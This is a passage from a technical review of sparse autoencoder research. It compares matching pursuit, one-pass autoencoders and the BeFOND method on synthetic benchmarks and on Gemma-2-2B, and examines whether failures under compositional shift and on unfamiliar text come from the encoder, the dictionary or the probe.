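On a real model, nobody can check whether matching pursuit scored poorly because its features were wrong or because the tests were. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built synthetic activations for which the answer is known. Their standard data set has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and each activation comes from four steps:

1. Choose which features are active. The most common has a 40% chance and the rarest 0.05%, with weak correlations between features.
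2. Apply a hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which a child can be active only when its parent is, and no two children of the same parent can be active together.
3. Draw a strength for each active feature, averaging between 4 and 5, and scale each child's strength by its parent's.
4. Multiply each feature's direction by its strength, and add the results and a constant offset.

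On average, 34 features are active at once, and a feature's largest overlap with any other is about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The autoencoders have only 4,096 atoms, fewer than the number of features, because the same is presumably true of autoencoders trained on language models.

The benchmark measures how much of the variance in the activations an autoencoder reconstructs, and it scores the autoencoder's features in two ways. The first score is a version of MCC that compares directions instead of coefficients. It matches atoms one-to-one with true features and averages the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. The second treats each atom as a detector for the true feature it most resembles and averages the detectors' F1 scores.

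The pattern from Gemma-2-2B appeared again at target L0 values from 15 to 45. Matching pursuit explained the most variance but did poorly on the two feature measures, MCC and F1, while Matryoshka autoencoders did best on both despite poor reconstruction. The benchmark results support the view that the matching pursuit features on Gemma-2-2B were worse, and that the probing test was not simply unfair to them.

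The best autoencoder reached an F1 of about 0.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained logistic regression classifiers on the activations, using the true labels, and these averaged an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Such a classifier computes one linear score and applies a cut-off, which is also how a JumpReLU encoder decides whether an atom is active. So on these data, the form of a one-pass encoder hardly limits detection, and most of the shortfall must come from what the autoencoders learn without labels.

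### How matching pursuit exploits superposition noise

To find out why good reconstruction accompanied poor features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 and trained every autoencoder at an L0 of 25. With fewer dimensions, features overlap more, and the one-pass autoencoders explained less variance, as expected. Matching pursuit explained more variance, but its MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that it was using chance overlaps between directions to lower its error.

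A rough calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that matching pursuit has already subtracted the features it can identify and that the residual points in an arbitrary direction. Subtracting the atom that best matches the residual by chance, out of 4,096 random atoms, removes only about 1% of the residual's squared length in 1,536 dimensions, but about 5% in 256 dimensions. Matching pursuit selects the best-matching atom at every step, so in a crowded space it can keep reducing the error with atoms whose features are absent.

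Here the solver returns features that are not in the activation. Bricken and colleagues worried about a different problem, that a solver might recover real features the model cannot access.

The exact scores show a more complicated result. Vafaii and colleagues repeated the experiment with somewhat different sparsity targets and without scaling children by their parents. The table gives the average MCC of three runs, each with 4,096 atoms.

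| Method | 1,536 dimensions | 768 | 384 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

At the standard 768 dimensions, matching pursuit has the lowest score of the four, as in the original benchmark. As features are packed into fewer dimensions, its MCC falls slightly, while the one-pass autoencoders lose far more. At 256 dimensions, its dictionary is the best in the table by a wide margin. So although matching pursuit exploits noise, one-pass encoding harms the dictionary more under heavy superposition.

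It is uncertain whether language models are that crowded. If feature directions are close to random, overlap depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that even ten trillion features would have an average largest overlap below 0.1 in 6,000 dimensions. Large models would then be less crowded than the standard benchmark, and one-pass autoencoders did better in less crowded conditions. But interference also depends on how many features are active at once, which nobody knows for a real model.

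### Which scores to trust

Many comparisons between autoencoders rely on SAEBench, a suite of tests for autoencoders trained on language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked whether SAEBench scores stay the same when a test is repeated, improve as an autoencoder trains, and track the ground truth on synthetic data.

The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing with 113 data sets. Repeated runs on one Gemma autoencoder varied so little that a difference in accuracy between two single runs was meaningful at 0.004 when the classifier used one coefficient and at 0.008 when it used five. Sparse probing also agreed with the ground truth on 35 autoencoders trained on SynthSAEBench, including some that used matching pursuit. Its rank correlation with MCC ranged from 0.48 to 0.87 for concepts that the dictionaries could at least partly cover.

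Two other tests measure the effect of deleting the atoms linked to a concept, and both failed the audit. At its standard setting, targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of −0.03 with MCC. On spurious correlation removal, a perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. In some settings, both scores got worse during training.

The matching pursuit autoencoders' poor sparse probing result on Gemma-2-2B is fairly reliable, because it came from the more reliable version of that test. The absorption result is less certain, because the audit did not cover the test that produced it. Chanin warns that even the best test distinguishes poorly between close variants of one design, so small differences in score are weak evidence.

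In another part of the audit, Chanin shuffled the atoms in a trained decoder, so that each coefficient was paired with the wrong direction. The scores for sparse probing and automated interpretability stayed the same, because both tests depend only on when coefficients are active. A one-pass autoencoder can therefore score well with a bad dictionary. A matching pursuit autoencoder computes its codes from the atoms, so a bad dictionary can lower its scores. Its low probing score shows that its codes were less useful, but does not by itself show that its atoms were worse than those of the other autoencoders.

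The same limit applies to the GPT-2 experiment, where the F1 score depended on predicting when a feature would activate. Chanin also cites a 2026 study by Anton Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders with random features matched trained ones on automated interpretability. The MLP's score of 0.83 is therefore weak evidence that its features are closer to the ones GPT-2 uses.

### Changing how the dictionary learns

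In October 2026, Vafaii and colleagues, including David Chanin, introduced BeFOND, a sparse coding method that had better results. BeFOND has no encoder and treats each atom as either present or absent. Inference starts with a low probability for every atom and repeatedly updates all the probabilities. Atoms that match the activation become more likely, and they make atoms that overlap with them less likely.

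The other half of the method is meant to speed up the learning of rare features. In ordinary gradient descent, the average update to an atom is proportional to how often its feature is active. The most common feature in SynthSAEBench is 800 times as frequent as the rarest. If the inferred codes are held fixed, a theorem in the paper implies that the slowest part of the dictionary would need at least 800 times as long as the fastest to shrink its error by the same fraction. With Adam, the optimiser that most sparse autoencoders use, it would still need at least 28 times as long, under similar simplifying assumptions. BeFOND uses natural gradients, which rescale each update by its effect on the probabilities that the model assigns to data. In the idealised case, this cancels the effect of frequency, so the model learns rare and common features at the same rate.

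Vafaii and colleagues tested the method on SynthSAEBench with 16,384 atoms, one for each true feature. The "mean-field" method in the table also uses iterative inference, but it learns its dictionary with Adam. "Revived" marks autoencoders whose training was changed to keep atoms from going permanently silent. The revived rows come from single runs, and the others are averages of three.

| Method | MCC | F1, all features | F1, rarest quarter | Atoms never active |
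|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1,672 |
| BatchTopK, revived | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 504 |
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 8,092 |
| JumpReLU, revived | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 367 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 5,159 |
| Matryoshka, revived | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 495 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 2 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 570 |
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | Fewer than 1 |

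Much of the apparent benefit of training with stronger inference comes from keeping more atoms in use. Matching pursuit initially scored far higher than the one-pass autoencoders, but half the atoms in the plain JumpReLU autoencoder had stopped activating and so could not learn features. Once training kept more atoms in use, the JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders overtook matching pursuit on MCC and overall F1 with the same form of encoder as before.

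BeFOND still beats every revived autoencoder on MCC and on both F1 scores, but the data suit it unusually well. When a feature is active in SynthSAEBench, its strength typically varies by only about a tenth of its average, which is close to the on-or-off pattern that BeFOND assumes. The standard benchmark scales child features by their parents, which makes strengths vary more, but Vafaii and colleagues switched that off. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that F1 fell for every autoencoder they tested when strengths varied widely, and BeFOND's score might fall more than most.

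Two further experiments help to show where the improvement comes from. In 256 dimensions, adding suppression between overlapping atoms raised MCC from 0.28 to 0.69, so explaining away matters a great deal in a crowded space. The learning rule matters too. BeFOND, which uses natural gradients for both inference and learning, reached an MCC of 0.50 after 1,000 updates. Versions that learned the dictionary by ordinary gradient descent had not reached it after 100,000, whichever kind of inference they used. However, Vafaii and colleagues tuned each version separately, so other settings also differed. Ordinary gradient descent is also a weak baseline, since the mean-field method reached 0.78 with Adam.

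### BeFOND on Gemma-2-2B

The test on real activations used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and 50 million training tokens. The table shows the results for dictionaries of 524,288 atoms. Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's set of JumpReLU autoencoders, and the one here was trained on 8 billion tokens. Probing accuracy is the accuracy of classifiers that use a single coefficient. RAVEL measures whether researchers can use the code to change one fact the model associates with something, such as a city's country, without changing others, such as its language.

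| Method | Probing accuracy | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.773 | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka | 0.774 | 0.743 |
| Gemma Scope | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.751 | 0.685 |
| BeFOND | 0.789 | 0.827 |

By the thresholds from the reliability audit, BeFOND's lead of 0.015 in probing accuracy is too large to be noise in the test. Its lead was too small to count with 16,384 atoms, where it was 0.003, and with 524,288 atoms when the classifiers used five coefficients. The RAVEL result is much stronger. BeFOND led at every dictionary size, and its margin here over the best one-pass autoencoder is 0.071, well above the 0.004 that the audit found meaningful. The audit could not check RAVEL against known features, because the test needs a real language model.

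RAVEL is also the most directly relevant metric for the argument for simple encoders. It scores the effect of changing a feature inside the model, so features that the model could not use would score badly. BeFOND's high score is evidence that iterative inference can find usable features, and it supports O'Neill and colleagues better than their own interpretability scores do.

When Vafaii and colleagues varied the number of inference steps after training, probing accuracy peaked within the first few steps, while RAVEL scores generally kept improving. The early peak in probing accuracy fits the results on synthetic data, where logistic regression classifiers detected features well with a single linear score. Long inference seems to help more with isolating a concept well enough to change it than with detecting that it is present.

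BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK. The mean-field method also ran 20 inference steps for each activation, but it scored lower than both BatchTopK and Matryoshka on probing accuracy and RAVEL at every dictionary size. So on Gemma-2-2B, iterative inference did better than a one-pass encoder only when the rule for learning the dictionary also changed.

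## When known features combine in new ways, does the encoder or the dictionary fail?

All the tests so far used inputs that resembled the training data. In a compositional shift, the inputs contain only familiar features, but in combinations that were absent from training. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July". Text about Christmas usually mentions December, and an encoder may have learned to rely on that. A monitor has the same problem if signs of deception turn up in a kind of task where they never appeared before.

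Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran the main experiments on this shift, using synthetic data, and have published opposite conclusions. In their abstract for the 2026 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, they blame the encoder, writing that the amortisation gap "dominates all other error sources" and that per-input inference helps substantially even with an autoencoder's own dictionary. In the preprint and a listing for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they blame the dictionary and report that replacing the encoder does not close the gap. Their detailed results contain evidence for both views.

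### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest experiment had three features in two dimensions, with up to two active at once. The training data contained features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, while the test data contained features 1 and 3 together. A standard autoencoder failed to recover the features, whereas sparse coding recovered all three up to scale, including on the new pair.

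The encoder might have been too weak, since a single linear map followed by ReLU cannot recover every code. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore added a layer of 256 units. The larger encoder recovered the features almost perfectly on the training pairs, but it was completely wrong on the new pair because it assigned every activation to a combination from the training data.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Take three unit-length atoms at 120° to one another, as in the earlier example. They sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three coefficients leaves x unchanged, and x determines only the differences between coefficients. Suppose that an encoder computes the following, replacing any negative result with zero:

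- for feature 1, z₁ − z₃
- for feature 2, the larger of z₂ − z₁ and z₂ − z₃
- for feature 3, z₃ − z₁

One hidden layer is enough to compute this. The encoder is exactly right whenever z₁ or z₃ is zero, which covers both training pairs. When features 1 and 3 are active together, at strengths 0.8 and 0.4, the encoder returns (0.4, 0, 0), so it halves feature 1 and misses feature 3.

A different encoder would get all three pairs right. For each feature, it would take the larger of its differences from the other two, again replacing negative results with zero. The two encoders give identical outputs on every training activation, so their training loss is the same. Adding capacity or more examples of the same pairs would not change that. By contrast, a solver with non-negative coefficients can rebuild x only by using d₁ at 0.8 and d₃ at 0.4.

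Both encoders in this example use the correct dictionary, so an encoder can fail on a new combination without any dictionary error. Vompa suggests that autoencoders may fail on new combinations because one-pass encoders can detect only what a linear method can separate. That restriction may contribute, but the example shows that an encoder without it can also fail.

Linear classifiers have a similar problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues analysed a classifier that perfectly detects, on the training pairs, whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5. On the new pair, feature 3 lowers the classifier's score. If the angles stay at 120°, the first atom is twice as long as the others, and strengths vary uniformly between 0 and 1, the classifier detects feature 1 only when its strength exceeds 0.5 plus half the strength of feature 3. Its accuracy is then 75%, because it misses half of the cases where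 feature 1 is stronger than 0.5 and makes no other errors.

### Withholding combinations at scale

The larger experiments use between 50 and 10,000 features, usually with 10 active at a time. Each active feature has a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the atoms point in random directions. For most runs, the number of dimensions follows the compressed sensing formula 2k·ln(N/k), where N is the number of features and k the number active. This gives 47 dimensions for 100 features and about 139 for 10,000.

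Barin-Pacela and colleagues withhold combinations by restricting the company that feature 1 keeps. The training data contain two kinds of example:

- Feature 1 is active, and the other nine active features come from the first half of the list.
- Feature 1 is inactive, and the ten active features come from anywhere else in the list.

In the test data, feature 1 is always active and the other nine active features come from the second half of the list. With 100 features, only 50 of the 4,950 possible pairs are new, but every test example contains nine of them.

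In training, feature 1 is always absent when any feature in the second half of the list is active, so an encoder can lower its error by suppressing feature 1 whenever it detects such activity. In the test data, feature 1 is always present when those features are active, so suppressing it is always a mistake.

MCC measures this failure only coarsely, because it averages feature 1 with many others. Two other measures focus on feature 1. For accuracy, the researchers train a logistic classifier on each method's codes to predict whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5. For the area under the ROC curve (AUC), they pick the single coefficient that best predicts this on familiar combinations and test it on the withheld ones.

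### Learning a dictionary with FISTA

The experiments compare autoencoders with two methods that run FISTA on each input. The oracle uses the true dictionary. The other method, DL-FISTA, has to learn its dictionary from the same training data as the autoencoders. It alternates between codes and atoms:

1. Start with random atoms.
2. Hold the dictionary fixed, and run FISTA to find a code for each training activation.
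3. Hold the codes fixed, and adjust the atoms to reduce the reconstruction error, keeping the length of every atom at 1 or less.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for many rounds.

Without the limit on atom length, the method could double every atom and halve every coefficient. The reconstruction would stay the same while the ℓ₁ penalty fell by half, so the atoms would keep growing.

DL-FISTA and the oracle use the same inference, so the gap between them shows how much performance is lost by not knowing the dictionary. The gap between DL-FISTA and an autoencoder is harder to interpret because the two differ in both inference and dictionary. DL-FISTA took about as long to run as the autoencoders for up to 1,000 features, but as much as 6,000 seconds for the largest problems.

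### Results on familiar and withheld combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues first varied the number of dimensions for problems with 50 to 200 features. The oracle's MCC on familiar combinations jumped to nearly 1 once the number of dimensions passed roughly the value the formula gives. DL-FISTA made the same jump but needed somewhat more dimensions. The autoencoders also improved, but their MCC levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5.

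They then increased the number of features, using 5,000 training examples each time.

| Method | MCC on familiar combinations | Results on withheld combinations |
|---|---|---|
| FISTA with the true dictionary | At least 0.95 at every size | MCC at least 0.83, accuracy about 0.97 |
| DL-FISTA | High for small problems, about 0.3 at 10,000 features | Small drop in MCC; accuracy about 0.92 for up to 500 features |
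| Autoencoders | 0.2 to 0.5 | Large drop; no consistent advantage over raw activations |
| Linear probe on raw activations | Below 0.1 at 10,000 features | Accuracy about 0.83 for up to 500 features |

The oracle's results show that the activations contain enough information to recover the features, even in new combinations. DL-FISTA fails on large problems, but about equally on familiar and withheld combinations, so its failure is not specific to new combinations. The autoencoders score low on familiar combinations and even lower on withheld ones.

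The autoencoders' codes predicted feature 1 no better than the raw activations did. This agrees with *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), in which adding autoencoder-based probes to a set of simpler ones brought no consistent improvement. The linear probe's results show that one prediction task is a poor test of recovery. At 10,000 features, its MCC was only 0.07, but its AUC for feature 1 was about 0.93 because it was trained on the true values.

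More training data helped DL-FISTA far more than the autoencoders. With 100 features, its MCC rose from about 0.5 on 100 examples to 0.98 on 1,000. At 1,000 examples, its accuracy on withheld combinations was 0.88, compared with 0.68 for the linear probe. The ReLU and TopK autoencoders levelled off at an MCC of 0.35 to 0.45, even with 100,000 examples. The JumpReLU autoencoder's MCC fell with more data, from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

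### The swap test

None of these comparisons separates the encoder from the dictionary. To do so, Barin-Pacela and colleagues froze each trained autoencoder's dictionary and computed codes in three ways:

- with the autoencoder's own encoder
- with FISTA, starting from zero
- with FISTA, starting from the encoder's code

All three gave an MCC of roughly 0.15 to 0.4, while DL-FISTA, which learns its own dictionary, reached 0.75 to 0.95 on the problems it could handle. Replacing the encoder also did not consistently improve accuracy on withheld combinations. The two FISTA runs gave the same codes after 100 iterations, as expected for a convex problem, so the warm start is a check that FISTA had converged and adds no separate evidence about the encoder.

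The researchers then compared the learned atoms with the true ones. With 100 features, DL-FISTA's atoms had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 with the true atoms. The averages for the autoencoder types ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. The atoms had the right lengths, and rescaling them made no difference, so the error was in their directions.

They also measured support precision, the share of activated atoms whose features are truly present. The table gives the results for 5,000 features, of which 10 are active. The last column is the number of activated atoms multiplied by the precision.

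| Encoder | Atoms activated | Support precision | True features found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | About 120 | 0.009 | About 1 |
| JumpReLU | About 300 | 0.005 | About 1.5 |
| TopK | About 10 | 0.03 | About 0.3 |

The researchers kept these atoms and refitted their coefficients by least squares. This lowered MCC further, which they take as confirmation that the encoders had chosen the wrong atoms. For ReLU and JumpReLU, the refit is weak evidence of this. The formula gives about 125 dimensions for this problem. In that space, 120 atoms can reconstruct almost any activation and 300 can reconstruct every one, so least squares can produce coefficients far from the true values even if the right atoms are among them.

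Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude from the swap test and the atom directions that the dictionary is the "binding constraint". They argue that autoencoders fail at both inference and dictionary learning, but that better inference cannot make up for atoms that point in the wrong direction.

### The TopK autoencoder at 100 features

One of the paper's results contradicts this conclusion. With 100 features, the TopK autoencoder learned a good dictionary, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true dictionary and 90% of its atoms close to true ones. FISTA with this learned dictionary reached an MCC of about 0.87 on withheld combinations.

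The encoder trained with the same dictionary did much worse. Its support precision was 0.49, so about half of the atoms it activated were wrong. Its MCC levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 in the experiment on training data, which used the same number of features. The comparison with FISTA is not exact, because the encoder's MCC is for familiar combinations, but FISTA scored about twice as high on withheld combinations, which are harder.

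Replacing the encoder raised MCC by more than 0.4, whereas improving the dictionary with five rounds of DL-FISTA, starting from the TopK dictionary, raised it only from 0.87 to 0.94. Most of the failure in this case therefore came from the encoder.

In the same experiment, when DL-FISTA started from random atoms, its MCC before any learning was already 0.30, because MCC picks the best match for each feature and some matches are good by chance. Many of the swap test scores are close to this baseline. A solver can't recover the features using a dictionary that performs like a random one, so we can learn little from the test about how good the encoder was.

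It is unclear whether TopK still learns a good dictionary on larger problems. Barin-Pacela and colleagues write that its advantage disappears, and report a cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.35 for autoencoders with 5,000 features. But a figure caption in the same paper lists TopK's similarity as above 0.9 at every size. The support precision of 0.03 at 5,000 features fits the lower similarity better.

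### A gain from tuning the solver

The swap test also put FISTA at a disadvantage. The researchers set its sparsity penalty λ to 0.1, but they had trained the autoencoders with a penalty of 0.0001. They checked whether the difference mattered by trying values of λ from 0.001 to 2.

With 5,000 features, FISTA did best on the autoencoders' dictionaries at a λ of about 0.5. At that setting, its MCC was about 0.4 for some types of autoencoder, compared with 0.25 for the encoder. The oracle's best MCC was about 0.95, so better inference closed about a fifth of the gap, even with a poor dictionary. The researchers call the improvement modest and keep their conclusion, which is reasonable in this case because most of the gap remained.

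Other passages in the appendix are harder to reconcile with it. In one, the researchers report that replacing the encoder consistently improved on the original autoencoders, with the largest gains on withheld combinations, and closed part of the gap. In another, on the number of dimensions, they write that the amortised encoder "remains the bottleneck". These passages agree with the abstract in the conference proceedings.

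### Autoencoders that were barely sparse or short of data

The poor dictionaries may have more to do with how the autoencoders were trained than with autoencoders in general. On small problems, the ReLU and JumpReLU encoders activated about 90% of all features. Their support precision was about 0.1. With 100 features, an encoder that activated every atom for every input would have about the same precision.

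A penalty of 0.0001 was evidently too weak to make these codes sparse. Without sparsity, training does little to push the atoms toward the true directions, because any 47 linearly independent atoms can reconstruct every activation in 47 dimensions if all may be active at once. The experiment therefore tests dictionaries from autoencoders that had not learned sparse coding, and a stronger penalty might have produced better dictionaries.

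The larger problems were also short of data. With 5,000 examples and 10 active features in each, a typical feature appears about 500 times if there are 100 features, but only 5 times if there are 10,000. At that size, the dictionary also has twice as many atoms as there are training examples, so it could store every example as an atom and rebuild the training data perfectly without learning any features.

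A rough calculation suggests that the autoencoders learned very little at this scale. Among 5,000 random directions in 125 dimensions, the one closest to a given true atom would have a cosine similarity to it of about 0.33, and the learned dictionaries scored 0.2 to 0.35. DL-FISTA did no better, at about 0.25, so the results for 5,000 features and above mainly show that 5,000 examples are too few.

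With 100 features, the autoencoders still performed poorly even with 100,000 examples, so lack of data cannot explain those results. But all the autoencoders shared the same optimiser settings, and the JumpReLU autoencoder got worse with more data, which suggests its training had gone wrong. These results are evidence about particular training runs, and researchers have trained much better dictionaries in other studies.

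### A swap test with a million examples

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran a similar swap test with far more data. They generated a million activations in 768 dimensions, with an average of 60 active features, and trained each autoencoder on them five times over. Even with 12,288 features, each appeared nearly 5,000 times. They then kept the dictionaries and replaced the encoders with FISTA.

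The table shows the results when all features were equally common. Atom similarity is the average cosine similarity between learned and true atoms. The last column gives the share of the encoder's MCC shortfall (1 − MCC) that FISTA removed.

| Autoencoder | Features | Atom similarity | MCC, encoder | MCC, FISTA | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 85% |
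| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 83% |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 26% |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 1% |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 62% |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 15% |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 | None |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 | None |

Most of the remaining error came from the encoder when the dictionary was good, but replacing the encoder barely reduced the error when the dictionary was bad. The same pattern explains the results of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, whose TopK dictionary at 100 features was good but whose others were mostly bad. A swap test therefore measures the encoder's contribution only for the dictionary tested, and a result from a bad dictionary does not carry over to a good one.

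Autoencoders sometimes learn the right directions, but it is hard to predict when. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test with 3,200 features in only 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. Three types of autoencoder explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. TopK recovered nearly all of them in one version of the test. In the other version, some features were more common than others, and every type found only the most common ones.

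Choi and colleagues did not withhold any feature combinations, so the encoder errors in their table arose on familiar data. New combinations would probably increase these errors, because an encoder, unlike FISTA, can rely on combinations that no longer hold. Their experiment does not show how large the increase would be.

### Bad atoms can come from bad codes

Even where the dictionary limits recovery, the encoder's errors during training may have made the dictionary bad. The swap test cannot detect this, because it replaces the encoder only after training.

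Choi and colleagues tested a method that uses per-input inference throughout training. It resembles DL-FISTA, with two additions:

- After FISTA has chosen the atoms, the method refits their coefficients without the ℓ₁ penalty, which undoes the shrinkage.
- A penalty pushes apart atoms that are active together and point in very similar directions.

The method recovered both the atoms and the codes almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings, including those with 12,288 features and those where some features were much rarer than others. With 12,288 equally common features, the ReLU autoencoder's atom similarity was 0.37 and TopK's was 0.18. The data therefore contained enough information to learn the dictionary, but the autoencoders' training failed to extract it.

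Per-input inference was not the only difference, and it was not enough by itself on real activations. When Choi and colleagues left out both additions on Pythia-160M, 9,767 of the 12,288 atoms never became active. Refitting the coefficients brought all of them back into use. DL-FISTA has no refitting step, so shrunken coefficients may also have hurt it on large problems, though the shortage of data would have been enough to make it fail.

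Barin-Pacela and colleagues partly accept this point. They describe the bottleneck as the amortisation of dictionary learning rather than of inference. On that reading, the dictionary is what limits a finished autoencoder, but the encoder may still be the original cause of the problem.

### Encoder or solver, learned or true dictionary

To tell how much of the failure comes from the encoder and how much from the dictionary, we need results for both kinds of inference with both kinds of dictionary. The table lists the four combinations and the MCC scores available for each.

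| | Autoencoder's dictionary | True dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| **One-pass encoder** | 0.2 to 0.5 on familiar combinations, lower on withheld ones | Tested on familiar combinations only, in a small problem |
| **Per-input solver** | Mostly 0.15 to 0.4; about 0.87 for TopK with 100 features | At least 0.95 on familiar combinations and 0.83 on withheld ones |

Barin-Pacela and colleagues filled three of the cells but did not test an encoder with the true dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues tested one and found that a solver did better, but they used 16 features and withheld no combinations of features.

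The missing result matters because the two errors interact. Suppose the encoder and solver both score 0.3 with the learned dictionary, and the solver scores 0.95 with the true one. These three scores don't determine how an encoder trained with the true dictionary would score. If it also scored 0.95, the dictionary would be the whole problem. If it scored 0.4, correcting the dictionary alone would gain only 0.1, and keeping the learned dictionary but switching to the solver would gain nothing. Reaching 0.95 would require both changes, so calling either the dictionary or the encoder the bottleneck would be arbitrary.

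The limited evidence suggests that the encoder fails rather than the dictionary. In the three-atom example, the encoder failed on the new pair even though it had the true dictionary, but that example was constructed to show that such a failure is possible. The TopK autoencoder with 100 features comes closest to a real test, because its dictionary was nearly correct and its encoder still chose the wrong atom about half the time.

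The missing experiment would be easy to run on the existing synthetic data. Researchers would fix the dictionary to the true one, train an encoder on the familiar combinations, and compare it with FISTA on the withheld ones. If the encoder fit the familiar combinations but not the withheld ones, the difference would measure the effect of the compositional shift on the encoder alone.

### Probing Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B

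Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried dictionary learning with FISTA on two language models. For Pythia-70M, they trained dictionaries of 2,048 atoms on 50,000 tokens. They tested probes on eight text classification data sets, each with 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. For Gemma-2-2B, they used activations from layer 12 and dictionaries of 16,384 atoms.

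Very small differences between methods would mean little in tests of this size. If a probe is right 85% of the time, its accuracy on 1,000 test examples has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points for one data set, or 0.4 points for the average of eight. The training set for Pythia-70M was also tiny, with about 24 tokens per atom, compared with more than 9,000 per atom for the matching pursuit autoencoders that Chanin trained on Gemma-2-2B.

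The probes' training and test examples came from the same data sets, so these results do not show how the methods handle new combinations of known features. Even a large margin would have shown only that one method's codes were more useful on familiar text.

Choi and colleagues ran a larger test on familiar text, with 500 million training tokens and 113 classification tasks, and found little difference between their method and the best one-pass autoencoders. Probes using a single coefficient from their method's codes averaged an AUC of 0.73 on Pythia-160M and 0.74 on GPT-2 Small, compared with 0.73 and 0.75 for the autoencoders. Their method had recovered synthetic features almost perfectly where autoencoders failed, but it gave no advantage in probing on real text.

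## What explains failures on unfamiliar text and activations?

In the synthetic experiments, researchers withheld combinations of features and compared each code with the true one. Nobody knows the true codes for real text, so most tests of real distribution shifts train a probe on the codes of familiar examples and apply it to unfamiliar ones. A fall in accuracy could therefore come from the probe as well as from the encoder, the dictionary or the objective.

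### How a probe can fail on correct codes

A probe can fail on unfamiliar text even if the autoencoder's codes are always right. For example, an autoencoder might have one atom for harmful requests and another for role-play, and every harmful prompt in the training set might involve role-play while no harmless prompt does. Either coefficient then separates the two groups perfectly, so the training data can't determine which one a single-coefficient probe should use. If the probe uses role-play, it will miss plainly worded harmful requests and flag harmless fiction. Replacing the encoder with a solver wouldn't help, because the solver could at best return the same codes.

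Two extra probes help to locate such a failure. Researchers can train the first on the codes of the unfamiliar examples. If it succeeds, those codes contain the information, and the original probe relied on the wrong coefficients. Researchers can train the second on the raw activations of the familiar examples. If it transfers to the unfamiliar examples and the original probe does not, the activations contain a direction that works in both settings, and either the codes lost it or the original probe failed to use it. Researchers would still need a swap test to tell encoder error from dictionary error.

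### Answerable questions in five data sets

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, ran both extra probes in a study of answerability, meaning whether a model has the information it needs to answer a question. They took a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 131,000 atoms for an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model. Using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, they searched for single atoms that separated answerable from unanswerable questions. They then tested the best atoms on four other data sets:

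- IDK, with similar questions about very short passages
- BoolQ, with yes-or-no questions
- equations, some of which contain an undefined variable
- questions about the ages of film stars and of people with invented names

At layer 31, the best atoms reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on SQuAD, and a linear probe on raw activations reached 0.9. Both transferred unevenly to the new data sets. Several atoms and the linear probe did well on the equations, and a few atoms matched the linear probe on IDK. A few atoms also did well on the film stars, where the linear probe did badly. Accuracy on BoolQ was poor. The linear probe's accuracy on the new data sets varied widely with the sample of SQuAD used for training, so unreliable transfer is not limited to autoencoders.

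When Heindrich and colleagues searched each data set separately, they found an atom with an accuracy above 0.8 for every one. Luck can't explain this, since the best of 131,000 useless atoms would reach only about 0.6 even on the smallest data set. At layer 20, the good atoms for BoolQ, the equations and the film stars differed from those found on SQuAD. The codes therefore contained useful information, but the search on SQuAD picked the wrong coefficients for the other data sets. Using up to five atoms together improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single atom on the others.

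These atoms may still represent something narrower than answerability. For example, an atom that detects famous names would do well on the film stars but would not help with equations. The dictionary may have no atom for answerability in general, and the model may have no such feature either.

A JumpReLU threshold that suits familiar text could remove weak but useful scores on unfamiliar inputs. Heindrich and colleagues found the same overall pattern before and after applying the threshold, so the threshold alone does not explain the poor transfer. But the experiment cannot rule out errors in the encoder's weights, which produce the scores.

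### Changes of language and names

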